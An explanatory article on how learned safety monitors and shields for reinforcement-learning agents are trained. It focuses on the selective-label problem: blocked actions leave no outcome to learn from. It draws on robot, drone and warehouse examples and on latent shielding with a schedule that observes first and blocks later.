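# Observing or Blocking: How Learned Safety Monitors Are Trained When Blocked Actions Have No Known Outcome

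## What a learned safety monitor is and how it is trained

A safety monitor checks each action an agent proposes and, if it has the authority, blocks those it judges unsafe before they take effect. The agent is usually a machine-learning system that controls something, such as a robot, a drone or a video game character. Engineers can derive a monitor's rules from a description of the environment, or they can fit a statistical model to records of past actions and what followed them. The second method produces a learned safety monitor, which predicts whether a proposed action will cause harm. Most work on learned monitors belongs to safe reinforcement learning, a field that studies how to keep agents from doing damage while they learn and afterwards.

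### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The agent learns by changing this policy to increase its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. Steps are grouped into episodes, each of which begins in a starting state and ends when the agent reaches its goal, fails or runs out of time.

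The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a table of transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which gives the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent does not know this table, so it has to learn what actions do by taking them, including some that do not look best at the moment. Researchers call this exploration. Commonly, the agent picks an action at random with some small probability and otherwise picks the best one it knows.

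Exploration also causes harm during training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to uncertainty, since an agent that does not yet know what its actions do will choose some harmful ones. Penalties for harm are a limited remedy because a penalty comes after the damage and competes with the rewards for risky behaviour. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with such penalties and no monitor in several small simulated worlds. In one of them, the agent is rewarded for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. These frequent rewards outweighed the penalty, and the final policy had a 99.2% chance of crashing in any given episode.

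*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, a simulated warehouse where a fork-lift unit fetches packages from shelves and brings them to an exit while other units use the same corridors. The unit gains points for loading and delivering packages, loses one point per step and receives 500 for finishing the job. If it collides, it loses 500 points and the episode ends. Over 300 training episodes without a monitor, the unit finished the job 16% of the time.

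Suppose a simpler robot of the same kind carries packages along aisles between shelves, and a monitor may stop it when it comes near a shelf. Harm means a collision with a shelf within the next ten steps. Early in training, the robot's policy does not account for braking distance, and the robot sometimes turns into an aisle too fast.

### The monitor loop

With a monitor in place, each step of an episode runs as follows.

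1. The agent receives the current state (the robot's position, its speed, the distance to the nearest shelf) and proposes an action, say a turn into the aisle at full speed.
2. The monitor gives this combination of state and action a score, usually an estimated probability of harm. Suppose the score is 0.12.
3. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. If the threshold is 0.05, the verdict on the turn is "unsafe".
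4. If the monitor has permission to intervene, another action replaces the turn, and the robot brakes. Otherwise the robot makes the turn.
5. The system logs the state, the proposed action, the score, the verdict, the action that the robot actually carried out, and what happened next.

The threshold sets how much risk the designer accepts. Könighofer and colleagues compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 for a simulated drone that delivers packages in wind, where each number caps the probability of a crash within 20 steps. The drone crashed less during training with lower thresholds. But with the zero threshold it took a long detour around a building, and it learned faster and earned more reward with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 than with the zero threshold or no monitor. Jansen and colleagues instead used a relative standard, which allows an action if its risk is within a set multiple of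 the risk of the safest action available. A relative standard always leaves the robot at least one move, even in a crowded corner where every move is dangerous and an absolute limit would forbid them all.

When the monitor blocks an action, a rule called the backup policy chooses a substitute. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions three options: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the least risk, and the safe action that the agent values most. The last option changes the agent's learned behaviour least.

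The monitor can also act before the agent chooses, by scoring every available action and letting the agent pick only from those that pass. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this preemptive shielding, and calls the override in the steps above post-posed shielding. Preemptive shielding leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an input, and only some do. Overriding works with any learning algorithm, and even with an agent whose policy no longer changes.

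Overriding an action makes it unclear which action should get credit for the reward. If the robot proposes full speed and the monitor brakes, the robot receives a reward for braking, which it did not propose. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Under either rule, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the monitor has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the replacement. After an override, the log contains the proposed action and the monitor's verdict, but no outcome for that action. If unsafe actions are masked instead, the log contains no such proposal because the agent never had the option.

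### Shields computed from a known model

A shield is a monitor that restricts an agent to actions that are safe according to a model of the environment. In the original 2017 version, the shield is computed rather than learned. Engineers supply a safety specification and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never runs dry". An algorithm then treats the situation as a game against the environment and computes the set of states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely, even if the environment makes the worst moves the model permits. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in this set.

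Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit. This rule can be calculated from the tank's specifications without observing an overflow.

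Absolute safety is often unattainable, since another vehicle may always do something odd, and later shields therefore work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and p(s′) is the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve from s′ in the steps that remain. In the warehouse of Jansen and colleagues, a probabilistic shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of finished jobs during training from 16% to 71%.

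The shield does not need a record of what happened after past actions. Its verdict on a fast turn follows from the model, regardless of how often the robot has tried that turn. Jansen and colleagues did use observations to estimate the habits of the other fork-lifts, but they gathered them beforehand in small layouts, so the shield's later blocking could not reduce that data.

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its model. If the warehouse model omits wet floors, the shield will allow a speed at which the robot slides into the shelf. Writing a faithful model also takes expertise that many reinforcement learning practitioners lack. Pranger and Könighofer, who built software to make shields easier to use, regard this as the main remaining barrier.

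### Monitors learned from data

Where no such model exists, the monitor has to learn from the log. Its verdicts depend on labels, which record what an action led to.

The simplest design is a classifier, which takes a state and an action and returns the probability that harm follows. Engineers train it on logged examples that carry the mark "harmful" or "harmless". The difficulty is delay. The robot hits the shelf at step 40, but the mistake was the turn at step 36, and a classifier that learns from the outcome of single steps will miss the connection. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, give this as the reason for using a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the probability of future failure after a given action in a given state. They define it by a recursion:

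Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount factor that makes distant failures count for less, and E is the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. Training adjusts a neural network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on the logged steps. A collision first raises the score of the step before it, then the score of the step before that, and eventually the turn into the aisle is scored as dangerous too.

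Critics differ in the errors they tend to make and in how a bad score affects the robot's action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so its errors tend towards caution. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the critic guides a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible, so the robot might take the turn more slowly instead of stopping. Neural-network critics generally lack the guarantees of a computed shield. *FAITH* (2026), a method that doesn't require known dynamics, explicitly describes its learned safety condition as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate.

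The recursion depends on the continuation policy, which picks the next action a′. A fast turn is fairly safe if the robot will brake right after it and dangerous if the robot will keep accelerating, so the same turn can have two different scores. Shields computed from a model usually assume that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, which can underestimate the risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that can take a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster at each of four steps, under a rule that total risk must not exceed 10%. The shield allows the gamble every time, because one gamble followed by caution would satisfy the rule, but an agent that gambles four times has a total risk of about 34%.

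Srinivasan and colleagues assume instead that the agent will continue under the critic's restrictions. They argue that if the critic were trained on everything the agent did, a cautious action could get a bad score merely because the agent behaved recklessly afterwards. In *FAITH*, a separate backup policy supplies the next action.

A third design learns the model first and computes a shield from it. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their system counts where each action has led, turns the counts into a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield at intervals as the ranges narrow. Suppose the estimated risk of the fast turn is between 10% and 30%, and the warehouse's limit is 20%. A shield based on the worst case blocks the turn, while one based on the best case allows it. *Robust Shielding for Safe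 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples transitions and builds the shield before training the agent with the shield active. With too few samples, the ranges are so wide that no shield can meet the required safety level. Both systems use next states as labels, so no human or sensor marks an action as harmful. They still depend on data in the same way, because an action that nobody executed adds nothing to the counts.

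### Observe-only and intervening phases

Learned monitors differ in how they handle the fourth step of the loop during training. In an observe-only phase, the monitor records its verdicts but the agent carries out every action it proposes. In an intervening phase, the backup policy replaces any action the monitor flags. In the observe-only phase, the warehouse robot makes its fast turn despite the score of 0.12, and ten steps later the outcome of the turn is in the log. If the robot brakes instead, as it would in an intervening phase, the log contains only the outcome of braking.

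A false alarm is a blocked action that would not have caused harm, and a miss is a harmful action that the monitor allowed. Misses are visible in both the observe-only and blocking phases because the robot hits something. When the monitor blocks a harmless action, nothing shows that the action was harmless, so only an observe-only phase can reveal how often the monitor would stop the robot needlessly.

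Training schedules do not always fit one description. The shields of 2017 intervene from the first step, which is possible because they need no training, while some later shields start switched off. Srinivasan and colleagues first train in a setting where failures are tolerable, then move to the real task with the critic blocking actions. In that second stage, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as one trained without the critic. The critic also rejects actions above its threshold during the first-stage runs it learns from, so that stage is not purely observe-only.

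If the warehouse monitor stops the robot near a shelf during training, nobody finds out whether the robot would have hit the shelf, so a mistaken prediction of a collision can go uncorrected. Letting the robot continue while the monitor only observes provides that evidence, but the robot will sometimes hit shelves.

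## Why a blocked action has no outcome to learn from

Running the warehouse robot for longer does not supply the outcomes missing from the log, because the monitor keeps blocking the same turns.

### Two possible outcomes, one of them recorded

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, describes the situation with potential outcomes. Each proposed action has two of them. Y(1) is 1 if harm follows when the robot carries out the action, and 0 if it does not. Y(0) is the corresponding value for the case in which the monitor blocks the action and something else happens instead. Let D be 1 when the robot carries out the action and 0 when the monitor blocks it. The recorded outcome is then

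Y = D · Y(1) + (1 − D) · Y(0).

The log holds Y(1) for executed actions and Y(0) for blocked ones, never both for the same action. The monitor's score estimates the chance that Y(1) is 1. For a blocked action, the missing Y(1) is the counterfactual label, which indicates whether the action would have caused harm if the robot had executed it.

The log entry is the same whether braking prevented a collision or only caused a delay. It contains a proposed fast turn, a block, a braking manoeuvre and no collision.

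What happens after a block varies between systems. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, the agent receives a short explanation of the block rather than a substitute action. It then proposes another action from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries. Y(0) therefore depends on the agent's next attempts, but Y(1) of the first proposal is still missing.

Some missing outcomes can be found in other records. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that tests a model of complications within 30 days but has no data on patients who went elsewhere for follow-up care. The hospital can later fill the gap by linking its records with those of other providers. A blocked turn's outcome can't be recovered this way because the turn never took place. A designer can instead estimate the outcome from other data, let some similar turns go ahead,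 or ask people to guess. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses people's guesses for patients whose treatment left their recovery unobserved.

### Selective labels and overlap

Data have selective labels when the outcome appears only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, list the standard examples. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail, a lender learns about repayment only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees job performance only after hiring. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if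 only selected patients go on to the definitive test. Bail is the nearest parallel to a safety monitor, because detaining a defendant prevents a possible crime and also prevents anyone from learning whether the defendant would have committed it.

The obvious way to train a classifier on such data is to use the labelled cases and ignore the rest. As Chen and colleagues show, this minimises the wrong quantity. With t(X) for the classifier's prediction from the recorded features X, and Y* for the true label, training reduces

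P(Y* ≠ t(X) | D = 1),

the error rate among cases that went ahead. The designer wants the error rate among all cases. More data make the estimate of the first quantity more precise without bringing it any closer to the second.

Two conditions would make the problem solvable. Let U stand for everything relevant that the log does not record. The first condition is that, among cases with the same X and U, the decision D has no further connection with the outcome. The second is overlap, also called positivity:

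P(D = 1 | X, U) > 0

for practically every combination of X and U. If both hold and U is empty, executed actions can stand in for blocked ones with the same features. Suppose the robot carries out one in ten of its fast turns at a given speed and distance, and which one has nothing to do with danger. The executed tenth then shows how often the other nine would have ended in a collision.

Overlap fails when the monitor is deterministic. Such a monitor computes a score from the recorded features and blocks the action whenever the score exceeds the threshold. The first condition holds because the decision depends only on X, which the log records. But P(D = 1 | X) is either 0 or 1 for any given set of features. If the monitor blocks a turn at 2 metres per second one metre from the shelf, it blocks every turn with the same features, so the log has no executed turn of that kind to compare.

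Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, obtain exact answers about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when overlap holds strictly and labels are missing at random, meaning that their absence carries no further information once the features are known. Without restrictions on the selection, they obtain only a range. Under their definition, a deterministic monitor's labels are missing at random, but overlap fails. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently. It discusses a predictor that decides which computations or actions an AI system should spend resources on, and calls its labels missing *not* at random because the predictor's own estimates determine which outcomes are seen. The difference between hidden causes and a lack of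 overlap matters in practice because recording more features can fix the first problem but not the second.

Randomness can provide outcomes for flagged actions only if those actions have some chance of going ahead, for instance through random release at a known rate. Wang and colleagues point out that a "soft" gate, which chooses at random among the candidates that pass its threshold, still gives those that fail no chance.

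A human supervisor creates a different problem. Suppose a person sometimes stops the robot because of a puddle on the floor, and the log records only speed and position. Some turns at 2 metres per second now go ahead and others are blocked, so overlap may hold for the recorded features. But the executed turns are mostly on dry floor, so their collision rate understates the danger of the blocked ones. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes the same problem in heart patients, where the decision to test depends on clinical information that the model never receives.

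Chen and colleagues try to use differences between supervisors. If actions are assigned to supervisors at random, all supervisors face the same mix, and a lenient one might have allowed an action that a strict one blocks. Suppose two supervisors judge 1,000 actions each. The lenient one allows 950, of which 20 cause harm, and the strict one allows 850, of which 6 do. The additional 100 actions came with 14 additional harms. If the supervisors' disagreements were unrelated to how dangerous an action is, 14% would be the harm rate of all actions, including those that both would block. But the rate in this example can be at most 7%, because the lenient supervisor saw 20 harms and blocked only 50 actions. Supervisors presumably disagree most about doubtful actions, so the assumption will often fail for safety decisions. Chen and colleagues also consider it too strong and derive ranges for cases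 where it does not hold. A single automatic monitor with one threshold provides no such variation.

### A log of 1,000 proposed actions

Suppose the robot proposes 1,000 actions and the monitor blocks 100 of them. Of these 100, 30 would have caused harm, but nobody can see this in the log. Of the 900 actions the robot carries out, 9 cause harm. The true harm rate of the robot's proposals is therefore 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%.

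An analyst who has only the log must decide how to treat the 100 blank labels, and each simple choice gives a wrong harm rate. Leaving out the blocked actions gives 9 in 900, or 1.0%, but this assumes that blocked actions are no more dangerous than the others, which would make the monitor useless. Counting them all as harmful gives 10.9%, and counting them all as safe gives 0.9%.

The choice has larger effects on precision and recall, the two usual measures of a monitor's quality. Precision is the share of blocked actions that would have caused harm, here 30%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor blocked, here 30 of 39, or 77%.

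| Treatment of the 100 blocked actions | Harm rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels (30 harmful) | 3.9% | 30% | 77% |
| Left out | 1.0% | – | – |
| All counted as harmful | 10.9% | 100% | 92% |
| All counted as safe | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

Without further assumptions, anywhere from 0 to 100 of the blocked actions in the log could have been harmful. The harm rate could therefore be between 0.9% and 10.9%, precision between 0 and 100%, and recall between 0 and about 92%. The range for the harm rate is ten percentage points wide because the monitor blocked 10% of the actions, and it would be just as wide for ten million actions in the same proportions.

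Missing outcomes can also make it impossible to tell which of two predictors is better. Mansouri constructs a case where outcomes are visible for a quarter of the population, half of them positive and half negative. One predictor always outputs "negative" and the other always "positive", so each is wrong on half of the visible cases. The comparison uses each predictor's average error on the half of all cases where it does worst. If every hidden outcome is negative, this error is 0.25 for the first predictor and 1 for the second, and the reverse if every hidden outcome is positive.

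Narrower ranges require an assumption about the hidden cases. Mansouri uses a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of a positive outcome may differ between hidden and visible cases with the same features. In the robot example, we assume the log records no features that distinguish the 1,000 actions. The executed actions have a harm rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. With Γ = 2, the harm rate of the blocked actions must lie between about 0.5% and 2%, which puts the overall rate between 0.95% and 1.1%. This range is narrow, but it excludes the true overall rate of 3.9%.

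The true odds of harm among the blocked actions are 30 to 70, about 42 times the odds among the executed ones. Any Γ below that ratio rules out the true odds. Harm is much more common among the actions a good monitor blocks than among those it allows, so choosing a small Γ assumes that the monitor barely works. Mansouri also assumes that every combination of features has some chance of being observed, which is more plausible for a supervisor whose decisions vary than for a fixed threshold.

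### Why misses are easier to correct than false alarms

The log of 1,000 actions records a state, an action and a collision for each of the 9 misses, and retraining on these examples raises the scores of similar actions. But the log doesn't show which 70 of the 100 blocked actions were false alarms, so there are no examples for retraining that would lower their scores.

Suppose the system lets the robot turn into each aisle 20 times and then blocks any aisle where the collision rate exceeds 5%. One aisle has a true risk of 3%, so the robot should be allowed to use it. There is about a 12% chance that the robot hits the shelf there at least twice in the first 20 turns. The system then estimates the risk at 10% or more and blocks the aisle, and the estimate never changes because the robot makes no further turns there. Another aisle has a true risk of 10%, and there is about a 39% chance that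 the robot has at most one collision in its first 20 turns. The system then wrongly allows the aisle, but it corrects the mistake after several more collisions because the robot keeps turning there.

In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) models this freezing mathematically. A decision-maker accepts or rejects a series of cases that all have the same unknown chance of success. It knows only how many cases it has accepted and how many of those succeeded. Only accepting a case changes these numbers, so a rule that rejects one case will reject every case after it.

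In Wei's model, stopping forever is the best policy when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, because at some point the information from another trial is no longer worth the expected loss. The best policy is more lenient at the start, when each outcome provides the most information, and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. If the goal is the average reward over an unlimited future, the best policy keeps accepting with some positive probability, whatever the record so far. How much loss a designer should accept to discover false alarms therefore depends on how long the monitor will be in use. The model has no features, so outcomes in one aisle provide no information about another.

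The problem may not show in the figures an operator can see. Suppose retraining makes the monitor stricter until it blocks 500 of the 1,000 actions, and the remaining 500 cause one collision. The visible harm rate falls from 1.0% to 0.2%, which looks like progress even if nearly all the newly blocked actions were harmless. Liu and colleagues warn of the same effect in bail decisions, where accuracy computed on released defendants can be misleadingly high if detained defendants would not have reoffended.

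### When similar actions can correct a false alarm

Training can still correct a false alarm if the robot carries out actions similar enough to the blocked one. The monitor's neural network gives similar inputs similar scores, so training on safe turns at one speed can also lower the score of slightly faster turns.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, state what this requires. Let α(x) be the true probability of the label for features x, and suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between two sets of features. An accepted case x₁ then limits the probability for a rejected case x₂:

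α(x₁) − L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ α(x₂) ≤ α(x₁) + L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

With many accepted cases, the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit apply, cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose the fast turn that the monitor scored at 0.12, above its blocking threshold of 0.05, was at 2.0 metres per second. The log contains many turns at 1.8 metres per second, with a collision rate of 1%. If the risk can rise by at most 1.5 percentage points for each additional 0.1 metres per second, the risk at 2.0 is at most 4%, which is below the threshold, so the block was a mistake. At 2.4 metres per second the upper limit is 10%, so we can't tell from the log whether blocking is right. Once the monitor allows turns at 2.0, their outcomes can be used to limit the estimated risk of slightly faster ones. False alarms near the boundary of what the monitor allows can be removed this way, but those far from it remain until the boundary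 reaches them.

The replacement action affects how much evidence the system collects near that boundary. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a system that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one tries actions on the edge of the safe set disproportionately often, whereas one that uses a fixed emergency manoeuvre mostly collects more examples of that manoeuvre. A robot that slows to the fastest permitted speed therefore produces more useful evidence about the next speed up than a robot that always stops.

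The weak point is L, which Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge cannot be determined from data collected under a deterministic threshold. The log shows how fast risk changes across the permitted speeds, but not beyond them. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so risk may change little over the permitted range and then rise steeply just past it. L has to come from knowledge of the machine or from trials above the threshold.

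### How retraining on accepted cases can reinforce an error

Generalisation can also make a model worse. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. For example, loan applicants alter their finances in response to a lender's scoring rule. The standard procedure is to deploy a model, collect data from the resulting population, retrain, and repeat. Under certain conditions, this converges to a stable model, one that best fits the population its own use produces. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, when each round supplies labels only for accepted cases, a single round of retraining can put the model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

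Their proof uses a small example that also applies to a monitor. There are two kinds of action. The feature x is −1 for 90% of proposed actions and +1 for the other 10%, and all of them are harmless. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and gives each action the score θ · x. A higher score means a higher estimated chance that the action is harmless, and the system executes the action if the score is at least 0.

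With labels for everything, training sets θ to 0, and the system allows both kinds of action. If θ instead starts at 0.5, the common kind scores −0.5, so the system blocks it and observes only the rare kind, all harmless. Raising θ to its maximum, B, fits these observations best because it increases the estimated safety of the rare kind, but it also lowers the estimate for the common kind. If B is 5, the estimated chance that a common action is harmless drops from 38% to 0.7% in one round, although the true figure is 100% and the system has observed no new common actions.

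The example does not rely on a performative effect, because the population stays the same throughout. It does depend on a very rigid model, in which evidence that one kind of action is safe must make the other kind look more dangerous. If the model had separate parameters for the two kinds, retraining would leave the blocked kind's score unchanged. The example shows that retraining can make an error worse, but not how often this happens in realistic monitors.

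Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected cases in the training data and using a worst-case loss for them, taken over the range of label probabilities that the smoothness limit allows. They tested this in a simulated lending market based on credit-score data, where each decision also changed the applicant's later score. The simulation ran for 400 rounds of 100,000 observations each. With the smoothness limit, the range for rejected applicants quickly narrowed to an average width of about 0.1, compared with 1 without it. Their method ended closer than any alternative to the stable model from a run with all labels.

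Among the alternatives, reusing data from earlier rounds performed almost exactly like training on accepted applicants alone. A doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model with weights for the chance of acceptance, diverged, perhaps because a fixed threshold violates its assumptions. The main experiments supplied the correct L. Errors of up to 50% in L left the model's loss unchanged to three decimals, but repayment in this simulation varies gently with credit score, so the experiment does not test a risk that rises abruptly.

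Like the lender's applicants, a monitored robot may change its behaviour in response to earlier decisions. If the monitor keeps blocking turns at 2.0 metres per second, the robot's policy may shift towards 1.9, and the next round of training data will contain different proposed actions.

### Harm depends on what happens next

The 1,000 actions were counted as if each action alone determined its outcome. In a sequence of steps, whether a turn "would have caused harm" also depends on the continuation policy, which supplies the next action a′ in the safety critic's recursion.

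The agent's policy is π, the backup policy is b, and the combination of agent and monitor is π_M, which follows π when the monitor allows the action and b when the monitor blocks it. The recursion has three versions.

- The agent alone: Q_π(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_π(s′, a′)], with a′ from π(s′).
- The agent under the monitor: Q_M(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_M(s′, a′)], with a′ from π_M(s′).
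- The backup policy: Q_b(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_b(s′, a′)], with a′ from b(s′).

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define the first two for rewards instead of failures. They call the value under the agent's own choices the virtual policy value, and the value under the actions that reach the environment the empirical policy value. The backup version is close to a verified safe action in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Every state that such an action can lead to must still leave some way to stay safe until the end of the episode, such as following a backup policy.

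The three definitions can disagree about the same turn. Suppose a fast turn carries a 2% risk of an immediate skid into the shelf. After a successful turn, the agent keeps its speed half the time and otherwise brakes safely. Keeping its speed leads to a collision 40% of the time. When the agent decides to keep its speed, the monitor intervenes nine times in ten and makes it brake instead. Without discounting, the risk of the turn is about 22% for the agent alone, 4% for the agent under the monitor and 2% if the backup policy takes over at once. With a threshold of 5%, a monitor built on the first definition blocks the turn, and one built on either of the others allows it.

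Each definition also needs different data. An observe-only phase gives the outcomes of the agent acting alone. An intervening phase gives the outcomes of the agent under the monitor, which change whenever the monitor changes, so labels from an earlier version may no longer be correct. Backup outcomes are available only for actions after which the backup policy took over and kept control.

Harm can come several steps after the action that causes it, so a block can also hide the outcome of earlier actions that the robot executed. Suppose the robot makes a fast turn at step 36 that would lead it to hit the shelf at step 40, but the monitor makes it brake at step 38. The log does not show what the turn would have led to without the monitor. If harm means a collision within ten steps, the log fully records what the agent would have done alone only when the monitor does not intervene in the nine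 decisions after the turn. If one in ten actions were blocked, independently of the others, only about 39% of executed actions would have such a record. Real blocks come in clusters, so the figure would differ, but many of the 891 apparently harmless actions may have been harmless only because the monitor intervened later. Under this definition, those actions would be misses that the log hides, just as it hides false alarms.

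### Two ways to log a replaced step

After an override, the choice of which action to record the outcome under also affects the monitor's own labels. Suppose the robot proposed a fast turn, but the override made it brake and it came to a halt. For training the agent, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists several options. The outcome can be recorded under the proposed action, with or without a penalty, under the executed action, or in two records, one for each action.

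Storing the proposed action keeps the record consistent with the agent's current policy, which some learning algorithms need. For a safety critic, the choice of which action to store determines what the label means. Storing the outcome with the braking action is accurate but provides no information about fast turns. Storing it with the fast turn, without a penalty, pairs that turn with the safe halt that braking produced. In the example of 1,000 actions, if braking never leads to harm, this labels all 100 blocked actions as safe and gives a harm rate of 0.9%. If a penalty is added and counts as harm, all 100 are labeled harmful and the rate is 10.9%.

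Recording no penalty for a blocked action is the more dangerous mistake. Each time the monitor blocks a fast turn, the log shows a fast turn followed by a safe halt. The more collisions the monitor prevents, the more of these records build up, and each retraining lowers the score for fast turns a little. Once the score drops below the threshold, the monitor lets the robot make the turn at full speed.

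## Observing first and blocking later

A designer can avoid this kind of corrupted log by training the monitor in two phases. The monitor first observes without blocking anything, and it starts to intervene only after it has learned from real outcomes.

The argument for observing first starts from the fact that an untrained monitor's network has random weights, so its verdicts are unrelated to danger. In the earlier example, 39 of the 1,000 proposed actions were harmful. If an untrained monitor flagged half of the 1,000 regardless of risk, it would prevent about 20 collisions and stop about 480 harmless actions, which is no better than parking the robot half the time.

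If the monitor blocks from the start, these 480 false alarms can go uncorrected, whereas an observe-only phase records an outcome for each one.

Observation also lets the designer test a monitor before it can block actions. If the trained monitor from the earlier example only observes, the designer can count its 70 false alarms and adjust the threshold. During the test, 30 collisions happen that blocking would have prevented, but the test is done only once, and the monitor may then be used for years. Wei's model of accept-or-reject decisions also supports observing first, since its best policy is most lenient at the start.

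### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) turned this argument into an explicit training rule. Its method, latent shielding, was designed for complex environments for which nobody had written a model, including ones the agent sees only as images. The agent learns a model of its environment from experience, and the shield uses that model to look ahead.

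The learned model, called a world model, compresses what the agent has seen into a latent state, a list of numbers with two parts, h and z. A fixed rule gives h from the previous latent state and the last action:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

The other part, z, is random and represents what the rule can't predict. The model estimates z twice, once with the current image and once from h alone, and training brings the two estimates closer together. The model can then use the estimate from h alone to predict states several steps ahead without new images.

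He and colleagues added a violation predictor, a network that labels each latent state safe or unsafe. The predictor learns from a signal that indicates after every step whether the agent has broken a safety rule. In their grid world, the agent collects targets and must stay off red squares. The shield then checks each action as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model plays out what might follow, 20 times in the grid world. The agent's own policy, with a little noise, chooses the later actions. Each imagined sequence covers two steps in the grid world and six in a driving task.
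3. The violation predictor checks every imagined state. A sequence counts as unsafe if it contains an unsafe state.
4. If the share of unsafe sequences exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

In the grid world, the threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. At 0.125, three unsafe sequences out of 20 are enough to block an action. The continuation policy is the agent's policy alone, because the shield doesn't check the later imagined actions.

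In this design, blocking mainly deprives the world model of data. The violation predictor labels states, so it labels a red square unsafe however the agent got there. But if the shield always blocks a certain move, the world model gets no examples of where that move leads and has to predict the outcome from similar moves.

He and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. If the violation predictor starts by labelling every state unsafe, the shield blocks every action the agent proposes. The agent then can't explore, the world model doesn't improve, and the predictor may never learn to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

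In their own system, the shield picks random actions when none pass, so the agent would still wander around and visit some safe states. But the training procedure replaces the reward with a penalty whenever the shield interferes, so every step would earn the same penalty and the agent would learn nothing about its task. A predictor that is wrong about only part of the grid could do more lasting damage, because the shield would usually find an action that passes and the agent would keep out of the wrongly labelled part.

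To prevent this, He and colleagues introduced a shield introduction schedule, a rule for when the shield is on during training. They recommend leaving the shield off until the violation loss, which measures the predictor's errors on logged states, levels off. In the experiments, the shield came on at fixed episode numbers. In the grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes of 500 steps each, on in every third episode until episode 20, on in every second until episode 30, and always on after that. Between episodes 10 and 30, the episodes without the shield still provided outcomes for actions it would have blocked. In the driving task, where a car has to stop close to a cliff edge, the shield came on after 60 episodes of 20 steps each.

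A flat loss is an imperfect signal for when to switch from observing to blocking. It means the predictor has stopped improving on the states the agent visits, but if violations are rare, this can happen before the agent has committed any.

The results are averages over five agents per method. The training figures cover the whole of training, with the shield off and on.

| Task | Training violations, no shield | Training violations, latent shield | Test violations per episode, no shield | Test violations per episode, latent shield |
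|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed layout | 2,306 | 1,262 | 2.25 | 0.30 |
| Grid world, generated layouts | 15,309 | 14,018 | 33.7 | 4.50 |
| Driving, controls stick 10% of the time | 90.0 | 58.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving, controls stick 50% of the time | 157.6 | 91.8 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

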